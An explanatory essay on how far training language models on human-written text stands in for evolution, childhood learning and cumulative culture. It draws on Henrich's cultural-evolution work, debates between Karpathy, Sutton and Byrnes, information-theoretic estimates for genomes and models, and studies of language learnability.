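# Human-Written Text as a Substitute for Evolutionary and Developmental Learning in AI

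## What the shortcut is and where the idea comes from

A person who can explain why bread rises draws on several kinds of learning. Evolution gave them a nose that can smell fermentation and hands that can feel dough turn springy. In childhood they learned the words and spent years handling things that swell, stick and collapse. The chemistry came from other people. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before nineteenth-century scientists worked out that it is alive and gives off the carbon dioxide that stretches the dough. A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such history. It starts as a huge set of random numbers, and after months of training on text it produces much the same explanation.

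The shortcut means training a model on human-written text so that the model need not repeat the evolutionary, developmental and cultural learning behind that text. For example, a model can write about bread because people who had senses, childhoods and a knowledge of chemistry wrote about it. Researchers disagree sharply about how much of that learning the text carries over.

### Four kinds of learning

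In biological evolution, animals whose genes suit their surroundings leave more offspring, and over many generations the population's genome accumulates a good deal of practical information. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, gives an example in Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich*. European explorers in the Australian interior lost their camels, and the camels thrived where their owners could not, because a camel can smell water a mile away and its gut can detoxify wild plants.

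Individual development is what one brain learns in one lifetime, and most of it is lost when the person dies. Cumulative culture avoids that loss because each generation learns from the last and adds to it, so knowledge and skill grow over generations. Machine training adjusts the numbers inside a program, called weights, until the output comes closer to a target set by the developers. Unlike a brain, the weights can be copied exactly onto another machine.

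Theorists of cultural evolution have modelled when each of the biological routes works best. Henrich explains that when the environment changes slowly, natural selection can encode suitable behaviour in the genes. When it changes so fast that the parents' knowledge is out of date, individuals do best to learn for themselves. Cultural learning works best at rates of change between these two. Language-model training doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it is fast but relies on material that people built up slowly.

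### Cumulative culture and the seal hunt

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that humans can live in almost every habitat on land because they learn from others, who learned from others before them. On this account, the techniques passed down add up to more than anyone could invent in a lifetime. The usual explanation is that humans are clever. The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker have developed this view most fully, arguing that humans evolved a general ability to reason about cause and effect, so they can invent tools and traps on the spot wherever they go. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reply that no individual is nearly clever enough to do that.

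Their main illustration is how the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic hunted seals through the sea ice in winter. A seal keeps several breathing holes open. The hunter has to find one under snow, because on bare ice the seal hears his footsteps and stays away. He opens the hole, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and feels out the chamber below with a curved piece of caribou antler to plan his thrust. Then he covers the hole again except for a small gap, tethers a bit of down over it, and stands motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moves, he drives the harpoon in with his full weight. The harpoon's head detaches but stays tied to a line of braided sinew, and he holds the line until the seal tires.

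Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, which quotes at length from Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, describes the remaining steps. The hunter still has to cook his catch, and because there are no trees, he burns blubber oil in a carved soapstone lamp with a moss wick. He has to get drinking water from old sea ice, which has lost most of its salt and which he must recognise by colour and texture. The antler comes from caribou, and he needs a bow to kill them. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows, so they made them short and lashed a web of sinew along the back to take the strain.

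The best-known test of whether an intelligent newcomer could work all this out is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage. Its ships carried three years of food and an extensive library, but ice trapped them at King William Island. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where, as Boyd notes in *Culture*, the Inuit had raised their children for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He sought out the local people and learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, then sailed on through the passage.

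Franklin's case is weaker evidence than it seems, because scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning weakened the men, and 129 sailors in one place needed far more food than a small Inuit band. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test because they were already expert Arctic hunters. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older, most knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and fishing spears. People remembered that these tools had existed, but for about forty years nobody could make them. When other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with the tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and Boyd and colleagues report that the population then grew.

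Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, describe how a population of modest intellects can develop such skills by inventing and selecting practices over generations, producing techniques that no lone genius could have. Bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, shows how little understanding this requires. Long leaching and toasting make it safe, but even a clever cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong, because the small doses that do harm over years are too weak to taste. Henrich's explanation is that people copy many things from healthy and successful neighbours, including recipes, and that copying errors are occasionally improvements. When anthropologists ask people why they follow such a procedure, a typical answer is that it is the custom.

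Cumulative culture is also hard to start. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal can use it to solve problems alone or to learn from others. When the others know little, learning from them isn't worth the energy, so culture never builds up and there is never much to learn. Henrich thinks human ancestors got past this barrier through luck: a climate that fluctuated at a suitable rate, hands free for tools, and life on the savanna in groups of perhaps a few hundred, large enough that somebody was usually doing something worth copying.

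The disagreement between these two accounts of human success matters for machines. If individual reasoning explains most of that success, human writing holds the products of intelligence, and a reader would still need the intelligence. If accumulated knowledge explains most of it, a learner that absorbs that knowledge gains a great deal. The evidence does not settle the question. Boyd and colleagues grant that people probably outdo chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning. In an experiment that Slate Star Codex describes, toddlers did about as well as apes at memory, logic and spatial problems, and far better at learning from another person. The Inuit passed on the seal hunt by showing and doing, and the library Franklin had with him did not help him.

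### Pretraining, base models and reinforcement learning

Language models take in their share of that stock through pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. Developers gather enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. After "yeast gives off carbon", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "dioxide". The training program then calculates the model's error, called the loss, from the probability *p* that the model gave to the token the writer used. The loss is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This procedure repeats over trillions of tokens, without anyone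 labeling or explaining the text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its training data. Turning a base model into an assistant takes further training on instructions or rewards.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a different signal, reward. The learner tries actions, and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely next time, so no one has to show it the right answer. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes a major advantage of RL: the learner makes its own data by acting, whereas pretraining can only draw on relationships already present in a fixed collection. The paper also notes that RL amplifies the most rewarded behaviour the learner already shows, and that in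 a large world the learner may almost never happen upon a complicated behaviour that brings any reward.

### From the child machine to GPT-3

Alan Turing anticipated both methods. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he suggested that engineers program a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make it easy to program, and he guessed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, an online history of the field, he had written in 1948 about educating machines by reward and punishment, which is close to RL. According to the same history, he used the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that a pupil can do without the usual senses as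 long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

Pretraining only partly resembles this plan. A model with random weights starts out blanker than the notebook Turing had in mind, and it trains on far more words than any child hears. Pretraining also lacks the condition Turing drew from Keller's case, two-way communication between teacher and pupil, because no teacher responds to the model's output.

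For most of the 2010s, the more prominent approach to general intelligence was learning from reward. Researchers trained agents, programs that act in an environment, to play games, often without human examples. In games such as Go, they did this through self-play, in which a program competes against copies of itself. Against a grandmaster, an untrained program would lose every game and never receive a reward to learn from, but a copy of itself is always equally strong. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced AlphaGo Zero this way, and other agents in the same research programme learned to play Capture the Flag in a three-dimensional world. The system that reached human level at *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate by talking, combined these techniques with a large language model, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues recount, and so drew on human writing.

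In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor. It was trained to predict the next token of internet text, yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen explained why prediction might be enough. He called people "the cyanobacteria of AI", after the microbes that released as waste the oxygen that later forms of life came to breathe. Humans similarly produce writing in bulk, and that writing depends on logic, causality, history and the permanence of objects, whether or not the writers mention them. He argued that a model that keeps getting better at predicting the writing must eventually learn these things.

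Branwen admitted that the argument had long seemed to him like a magic trick. Learning the useful signal might have required more text than exists, or the models might have gone on absorbing surface patterns and facts indefinitely. GPT-3 shifted his view because the gains continued at a scale of training that was still feasible. By the figures he cites, its training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day), roughly twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The comparison favors GPT-3 a little, since AlphaGo Zero played its one game better than any human and GPT-3 did nothing that well. Still, with roughly twice the computation, GPT-3 had learned from human text to do a very wide range of tasks at a passable beginner's level.

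GPT-3 was also relevant to the question of how culture gets started. Language has the same chicken-and-egg problem. Speakers have no reason to put rich meaning into sounds unless listeners try to recover it, and listeners have no reason to try until speakers do this. That may be one reason evolution took so long to produce human-like intelligence. A language model avoids this problem because it learns from a language that already exists and is full of human concepts. If this is right, the slowness of evolution is a poor guide to how long machines will need. But this would not show that predicting text also teaches a system to reason. In 2020 a sceptic could fairly compare GPT-3 with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

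Five years later, language models were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, partly thanks to RL on top of pretraining. The argument had moved to whether human text was the right place to begin. In the autumn of 2025 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that language models mimic people when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions. He quoted Turing in support. Patel raised Henrich's example of seal hunters, who could only have begun by imitating their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered such imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error and predictive learning that humans share with other animals. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the other side that autumn and described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

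They disagree about three questions. The first is whether a model that learns to predict human writing acquires only facts or also the concepts and habits of reasoning that produced them. The second is what people know but don't or can't write down. The third is whether a system that starts from human text remains limited by what humans could do or can go beyond it.

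## Pretraining compared with evolution, childhood and culture

In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy began his case for pretraining with a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother a few minutes after birth. Running takes difficult balance and timing, and the foal has had no chance to practise. Karpathy used the example against Sutton's hope for a single algorithm that learns everything from experience. He said animals don't work that way either, because they are born with a great deal already in place, and much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing.

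Engineers can't copy this process, because nobody knows how a genome specifies a brain that can run. Instead, they train a system to imitate internet documents, which brings it to the point where learning from reward becomes practical. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution", the version that works with available technology. But he thinks the resulting systems are closer to ghosts than to animals, since they consist entirely of software and mimic the people who wrote the documents.

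Patel objected that evolution and pretraining supply different things. A model's weights correspond roughly to the strengths of the brain's synapses, the connections between its cells. A fertilised egg has no synapses, and its DNA is far too small to list their strengths. So evolution must have produced something more like an algorithm that acquires knowledge over a lifetime, whereas pretraining sets the weights directly and stores facts in them.

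Karpathy agreed about the genome, but said that pretraining does two separate things. It stores knowledge, and it builds procedures, because internet text is full of patterns for a network to discover and continue. One of these procedures is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its input without changing its weights. Only the building of procedures resembles what evolution did.

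He suspects the stored knowledge does some harm. While writing nanochat, a compact program for building a small chatbot from scratch, he wrote his own routine to synchronise eight processors. The coding models of 2025 kept suggesting the standard one, which appeared many times in their training data. He would like researchers to remove much of the memorised knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving procedures.

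This answers Patel only if the procedures are general, and pretraining favours general procedures less strongly than evolution did. A genome is too small to store detailed knowledge of the world, so an animal that benefits from knowing its surroundings has to learn about them, whereas a large model can often reduce its loss by memorising.

### Which process takes evolution's place

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, emphasized this difference in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. Byrnes describes evolution and machine learning as each having an outer algorithm that edits an inner one. Natural selection edits the brain's algorithm through the genome, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, edits a network's weights.

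Byrnes's definition of the evolution analogy includes two further claims. The first is that the outer algorithm does most of the design, so the engineers can't say how the resulting system thinks or learns. The second is that the inner algorithm can then think and learn by itself, just as a person can work out a hard question without waiting for later generations to evolve.

Byrnes expects engineers to keep writing the learning algorithm themselves. Automated search suits something like an image classifier, which runs quickly and is too complicated to write by hand. A learning algorithm rests on fairly simple principles but may take weeks to run, so a search that had to run every candidate before judging it would be far too slow. In the comparison he prefers, the genome corresponds to the program code, a lifetime of learning to training, an adult's thinking to the trained model, and evolution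 to the engineers.

GPT-3 was an awkward case for Byrnes, because training had produced a network that held a lot of knowledge and could also learn a little from its input. He doubted that this combination would develop much further. If developers train a model to answer questions about a biology textbook, it can succeed either by learning from the book when it sees it or by already knowing the contents, and the more it already knows, the less it gains from learning. This conflict did not arise in evolution, because the genome was too small to store the contents. Byrnes also thought developers would have little reason to solve the problem of open-ended learning twice, once in the training procedure and again inside the network. He expected that if language models ever did lead to AGI, their weights would keep changing during use.

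His forecast has held up in part. The language models that reached gold-medal level on olympiad problems reasoned at length with fixed weights, which is probably more than he expected of the inner algorithm. But he had lasting, cumulative learning in mind, and these models don't retain what they work out in their weights unless developers train them again.

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar arrangement in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), a reply to people who dismiss language models as mere predictors of the next word. He writes that the brain comes from a series of nested loops, the outermost of which is evolution. Evolution could not put a mother's face or the words of a native language into the genome, so it produced algorithms that learn such things from experience. According to the theory of predictive coding,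 the most powerful of these algorithms has the brain constantly predict its next sensation and adjust its synapses to predict better. In his analogy, AI companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predictive coding.

On this account, pretraining resembles childhood. Alexander suggests that a child learns to add partly because knowing how to add is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". He admits that this is oversimplified and that the two kinds of prediction are not exactly alike. An important difference is that a child can act and see the result, for example by pushing a cup off a table, while a model in pretraining predicts a record that its output can't affect. The arithmetic example also works only because the teacher already knows how to add.

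The three accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different things. Byrnes and Alexander compare procedures, and pretraining's procedure does resemble learning in a single brain. Karpathy compares pretraining's role to that of evolution in animals, since both provide a starting point for later, faster learning. Neither comparison adequately accounts for culture, which produced the content of the text.

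Forecasts of AI progress can be distorted if they leave out culture. Some researchers expect AI abilities to jump suddenly because human abilities did. Evolution produced brains that learned much faster than evolution itself, and civilisation followed in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope replies that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. Cumulative culture, which was difficult to start, is a plausible one. Language models don't face this barrier, because the accumulated knowledge already exists when their training begins.

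### How much a genome and a model can hold

Patel's premise about the size of the genome is easy to check. DNA has four letters, so each position takes two bits, and the human genome has about 3.1 billion positions:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.78 gigabytes

In the interview Patel said three gigabytes, which is about what the sequence takes up as a plain text file with one byte per letter. The correction helps his argument. A language model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up

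70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits = 1.12 × 10¹² bits = 140 gigabytes

or about 180 times as much. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of our thinking, has more than 100 trillion synapses by Byrnes's figure. That is some 16,000 synapses for every bit of the genome, so the genome can't possibly list their settings one by one.

All of these numbers describe capacity, and the amount of information inside may be much smaller. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give a precise way to tell the two apart. Imagine that evolution runs many times from the same start, with selection and without it. For each possible DNA sequence *u*, ψ(*u*) is the probability of ending up with it under selection, and φ(*u*) is the probability when only chance is at work. The information that selection has put into the genome is

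D = Σ ψ(*u*) log₂ [ψ(*u*) / φ(*u*)]

Suppose chance alone would make all four DNA letters equally likely at some position. If selection always produces the same letter there, D is log₂ 4, or two bits. If selection only raises that letter's probability from a quarter to a half, and the other three share the rest equally, D is about 0.2 bits. Positions that selection ignores add nothing. The human genome probably contains far less than six billion bits of information in this sense, because a lot of it is random to some degree.

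The same caution applies to brains and models. Byrnes added a correction to his own post after a reader objected to his use of the synapse count: 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information at all. For models, the figure that needs care is one that Patel worked out for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. He took the version with 70 billion weights, put its training data at 15 trillion tokens, and divided the storage by the tokens:

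1.12 × 10¹² bits ÷ 15 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

This figure doesn't measure how much the model learned from each token. The weights take up 140 gigabytes even before training, when they are random numbers. If Meta had trained the same model on twice as much text, the figure would have halved, although the model would presumably have learned more. Storing each weight in 8 bits would also halve the figure, often with little effect on the model's answers.

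The figure does set an upper limit. At that precision, the network can retain an average of at most about 0.07 bits per training token, while an average token stored as plain text takes roughly 30 bits. The network therefore can't keep most of the detail, which fits Karpathy's description of a model's knowledge as a "hazy recollection" of the internet.

Patel contrasted this with the working memory that a model builds up as it reads its input, which grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. This comparison is even less reliable as a measure of information. The model computes its working memory from the text and the weights, so the memory can't contain information that wasn't in one or the other. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. The rest of the 320 kilobytes holds results that the model has computed in advance and can use immediately.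 This helps explain Karpathy's observation that a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its input.

### How fast selection adds information

Genome size limits how much information evolution could store, but we can't use it to work out how quickly evolution could store it. Biologists first approached this question by counting deaths, because one version of a gene can spread through a population only if animals with other versions die or fail to breed. J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of these losses doesn't depend on how strongly selection favours the new version. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts how Motoo Kimura then noticed that this number directly measures the information gained. If a version starts in one animal out of 1,024 and spreads to all of them, the population gains log₂ 1,024 =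 10 bits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used similar reasoning in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to derive a limit on the speed of natural selection. If two parents have 16 children on average and the population is stable, only two of the 16 live to reproduce, so each generation supplies log₂(16/2) = 3 bits of selection. He put the figure for mammals at about one bit.

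Kimura's equation holds for asexual populations but fails when there is recombination, the shuffling of the parents' genes in sexual reproduction. The physicist David MacKay calculated that a population gains up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For G = 6.2 × 10⁹, that is about 79,000 bits per generation.

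The square root comes from a model in which the genome is a string of ones and zeros and an animal's fitness is the number of positions it has right. Once a species is fairly well adapted, most mutations do harm, so mutation alone gives selection few improvements to choose from. Recombination gives each child a random mixture of its parents' genes. The children's scores centre on their parents' average but vary around it by an amount proportional to √G, as the number of heads does in a long series of coin tosses. If only the better half of the children survive, the average score rises by a fixed fraction of that variation, so each death can remove many bad genes at once.

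How much evolution could have written into the human brain depends heavily on which of these two rates is right. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations of 25 years. At one bit per generation, selection could have added only 30 kilobytes since then. That would be enough to adjust an ape's brain but not much else, which would fit Patel's view very well. At 79,000 bits per generation, the limit would be about 19 billion bits, three times what the genome can hold, so the speed of selection would not be the constraint.

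The one-bit limit is too low for humans because they reproduce sexually, but √G is probably too high. The calculation behind it assumes that each gene contributes separately to fitness and that genes alone determine who survives, whereas genes interact and many deaths are due to chance. Yudkowsky found MacKay's reasoning persuasive and wrote a simulation to test it. In the simulation, the number of bits that selection could support did not grow with the square root of genome size, though he admitted he didn't fully understand the program's behaviour.

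Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit, in which the size of the genome doesn't appear at all. The information gained in one generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is the size of the population and C measures how much its members differ in fitness. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction, and 2 when selection acts on both parents. In a large population this can come to far more than one bit. It is only an upper limit, however, and real populations may fall well below it. The paper also reports that selection gets the most information for a given amount of variation in fitness when it acts weakly on each position. Many human traits seem to fit that description, since they depend on large numbers of genes with small effects.

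Natural selection works from a poor signal, because the number of offspring an animal leaves doesn't identify which genes helped. In pretraining, every token comes with the right answer, and the training program calculates how each weight contributed to the error. This gives Llama 3 about 15 trillion corrections. Pretraining can therefore teach a model facts that hardly anyone needs, such as the date of a minor battle, whereas evolution could only build in what stayed useful for many generations, like the zebra's ability to run.

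### Comparing the amounts of computation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it might take to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. Two of her reference points, which she called anchors, were a human lifetime and evolution. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared, which comes to about 10⁴¹ operations. Tiny creatures such as worms account for much of that total because there are so many of them.

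GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of the lifetime anchor. For Llama 3 a common rule of thumb gives a good estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the 70-billion-weight version needed

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

which is six times the lifetime anchor. Developers seldom publish figures for their largest runs, but the comparison with evolution doesn't depend on them. A run a thousand times larger than this one would still fall short of 10⁴¹ by a factor of more than ten trillion.

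This gap doesn't measure how much work human text saves, because natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and most of those 10⁴¹ operations went into small animals finding food and avoiding predators. Engineers also designed the network and the training procedure, which on Byrnes's account are what evolution had to produce. The brain estimates behind both anchors could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

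The gap counts against the idea that broad ability requires as much computation as evolution used. The lifetime anchor has also been a poor forecast, since training Llama 3 used six times as much computation as a growing brain does, yet the model did not match an adult's abilities. Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

A better estimate of the text's value counts the computation that writers' brains performed while producing it. Someone typing at a normal speed produces about one token per second, so typing 15 trillion tokens would take about 475,000 years. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the writers' brains would have performed around 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, more than 2,000 times as many as the training run. This estimate is crude. It is too high because some of the text is duplicated or machine-made, but it also leaves out the time that the writers and their predecessors spent finding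 out what to write, which was surely longer than the time spent typing.

A blind search on a computer might well fail to find intelligence even with the 10⁴¹ operations that evolution used, although some people treat the evolution anchor as an upper limit. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained why in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Observers can only find themselves in places where evolution succeeded. If intelligent life arises on one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will still see that it arose in their own history, and their estimate will leave out the planets where it didn't.

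Shulman and Bostrom drew on animals outside the human line for evidence that avoids this bias. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Human observers would exist whether or not those animals had become clever, so evolution can't have needed extraordinary luck to get that far. But language and science appeared only in the human lineage, so this kind of evidence isn't available for them.

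Pretraining doesn't depend on the luck that evolution may have needed to produce human intelligence, because it uses text written by humans, whose intelligence had already evolved. For the same reason, we can infer little from the success of language models about how far a search like evolution would get without human writing.

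## What a model extracts from human writing by predicting it

Nobody specifies what a model should take from its text during pretraining. A fact, a concept or a method tends to end up in the weights when it lowers the loss. Averaged over a text of *N* tokens, the loss is:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here *q* is the probability that the model gave to each token xᵢ, and base-2 logarithms put the loss in bits.

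Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people's writing is never fully predictable. Suppose that half of the people who write "for lunch she made" continue with "soup", a quarter with "pasta" and a quarter with "toast", while a model gives these words probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. Its average loss is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits

A model with the right probabilities would average

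½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

Those 1.5 bits are the entropy of the writers' choices, H(p), and no model can average less. The other 0.25 bits are the model's divergence from the writers, D(p‖q), which is zero only when *q* equals the writers' own probabilities *p*. Because −log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂ (p/q), the same split holds for any text:

expected loss = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

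The second term has the same form as the measure that Hledík and colleagues applied to genomes.

A model's loss is the entropy of the text plus the divergence between the model's predictions and the true distribution, and training can lower only the divergence. Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, so the loss alone isn't enough to work out how much divergence remains. Some of the entropy comes from things the writers could see and the model can't. Someone who has just looked into the pot knows to write "soup", but a model that has only the preceding words can't be sure which word comes next.

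### When prediction requires calculation

Suppose an invoice reads "37 boxes at £48 each, total £", and the next characters are "1,776". The loss on that total depends on how much of the multiplication a model can do. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the totals it can't rule out, the figures are:

| What the model can do | Totals left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a four-digit number | 9,000 | 13.1 bits |
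| Estimate that the total is in the 1,700s | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Also work out the last digit from 7 × 8 = 56 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Multiply exactly | 1 | 0 bits |

No feature of grammar or style would reduce the model's loss from 13 bits to zero. Every partial method of multiplying lowers the loss, so training can move the model toward multiplication in stages.

A model could instead memorise the answers, which works for small numbers. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that a network can store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, so early in training memorising takes less space. But there are about 810 billion ways to pair two six-digit numbers, and most of the pairs in new text will not have appeared before. Branwen argued that as the data grow, a memorising network becomes enormous and still fails on new sums, and that learning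 arithmetic eventually becomes the simplest way to predict the text.

This argument concerns which solution is smallest, and training may not find that solution. Sums make up a tiny share of internet text, so a model can be bad at them with little effect on its average prediction error. Working out the invoice's total is also harder for the model than it was for the clerk, who may have used a calculator or scrap paper. The text records the answer without the working, and the model has to produce the first digit of the total after a fixed amount of computation.

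Some writers do show their working:

37 × 48 = 37 × 50 − 37 × 2 = 1,850 − 74 = 1,776

Textbooks, proofs, program code and forum answers contain many passages that proceed step by step, where each step takes only a small calculation from the text before it. A model that learns to predict these passages learns a procedure that it can later write out one step at a time.

A model can't calculate facts such as the name of Darwin's ship, the *Beagle*. The name has to appear in its training text, and the model can store it after enough repetitions.

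A model also learns concepts from text, though less visibly. A camera pointed at a kitchen table records millions of brightness values, and nothing in them marks where the cup ends and the table begins. The sentence "she put the cup down" has separate words for the person, the action and the object. The word "cup" also covers things of many colours and sizes, because people care about what they can drink from. Evolution, childhood and culture produced these divisions and groupings, and a model that predicts the sentence acquires them without seeing a cup.

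A language model can pick up quirks of human perception from text. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues had language models judge how similar pairs of years were. Larger models behaved as if they had a reference point in time, and they treated the same gap between two years as smaller the further the years lay from that point, roughly on a logarithmic scale. Human judgments of loudness and weight follow a similar rule, the Weber–Fechner law. A likely cause of the models' pattern is that people write more, and in finer detail, about recent years than about remote ones, so the text already contains this compression of distant years.

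### Levine's argument about copied minds

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this kind of inheritance may explain why language models resemble people. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), he suggests that training copies the function of human minds from their output, and calls it "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". He contrasts this with another explanation, that the brain could learn in a similar way to the models, since prediction is a simple method that yields many of the mind's abilities. Alexander's comparison between next-token prediction and predictive coding fits this second explanation.

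Levine cites video models as evidence. If people learned about the world by prediction, a model that predicts video should learn about objects and forces much as they do, since video shows the physical world directly. Levine says that such models had not matched the results of language models. On his account, language models acquired representations that people had already formed, without needing the learning algorithm that formed them.

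The opposing view, which is close to Branwen's, is that predicting text leads a model to build its own model of the world. According to *AGI Is Not Multimodal* in The Gradient, supporters of this view cite high benchmark scores and the similar internal representations that different kinds of large models develop.

The lag in video has other possible causes. Most of the bits in a video encode details such as texture, lighting and the exact position of every leaf, so a model can keep reducing its loss for a long time without learning that an unsupported cup will fall. Researchers had also done less with video. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) observe that the internet has plenty of both text and video, and that video captures things about the physical world that are hard to put into words, yet video generation had been used mostly for entertainment. The gap has since narrowed a little. In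 September 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that the video generator Veo 3 could solve simple mazes and pick out objects in a picture without training on those tasks. But Veo 3 takes written instructions, so it has learned from human language as well, and these results don't show what a model can learn from video alone.

Research on how models do arithmetic suggests that both explanations are partly right. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds two-digit numbers. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from people, but had developed a different method of adding during training.

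### Languages that people can learn

Text may also be easy to learn from because generations of learners have shaped the languages it is written in. Children reconstruct a language from the sample they hear, and irregular or confusing forms are less likely to be passed on. Simon Kirby, a linguist at the University of Edinburgh, calls this process iterated learning.

In 2008 Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith reproduced in a laboratory how language passes from one generation to the next. A volunteer learned random made-up words for coloured shapes that moved in different ways, and then took a test. The answers, including mistakes, became the language that the next volunteer had to learn. After ten rounds the languages were far easier to learn. In the first version of the experiment, this happened because they shrank to a few words, each covering many pictures. In the second version,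 the experimenters removed ambiguous words before passing the language on, and the volunteers, without intending to, produced structured words with one part for the colour, another for the shape and another for the motion.

*Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) points out that such experiments can't reproduce large populations or very long periods, so some researchers simulate them with neural networks.

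Human learners did this shaping, and a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, might not benefit from it. Noam Chomsky has argued that language models learn impossible languages just as readily as real ones. An impossible language breaks rules that every human language seems to follow. If he is right, the models have no preference for human-like grammar.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024. They altered an English text collection in several ways and trained a new copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on each version. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words. In another they put a verb's grammatical marking a fixed number of words after the verb. No known language has a rule based on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. The difference was largest for random shuffling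 and much smaller for the counting rule.

Because the loss includes entropy as well as divergence, a higher loss here does not necessarily mean that the model learned less well. Random shuffling makes the text less predictable, which raises its entropy, so even a perfect learner would do worse on it. A fixed rearrangement that a reader could undo leaves the text's total entropy unchanged, and only in that case is a higher loss a sign of worse learning. The smaller differences are therefore more informative.

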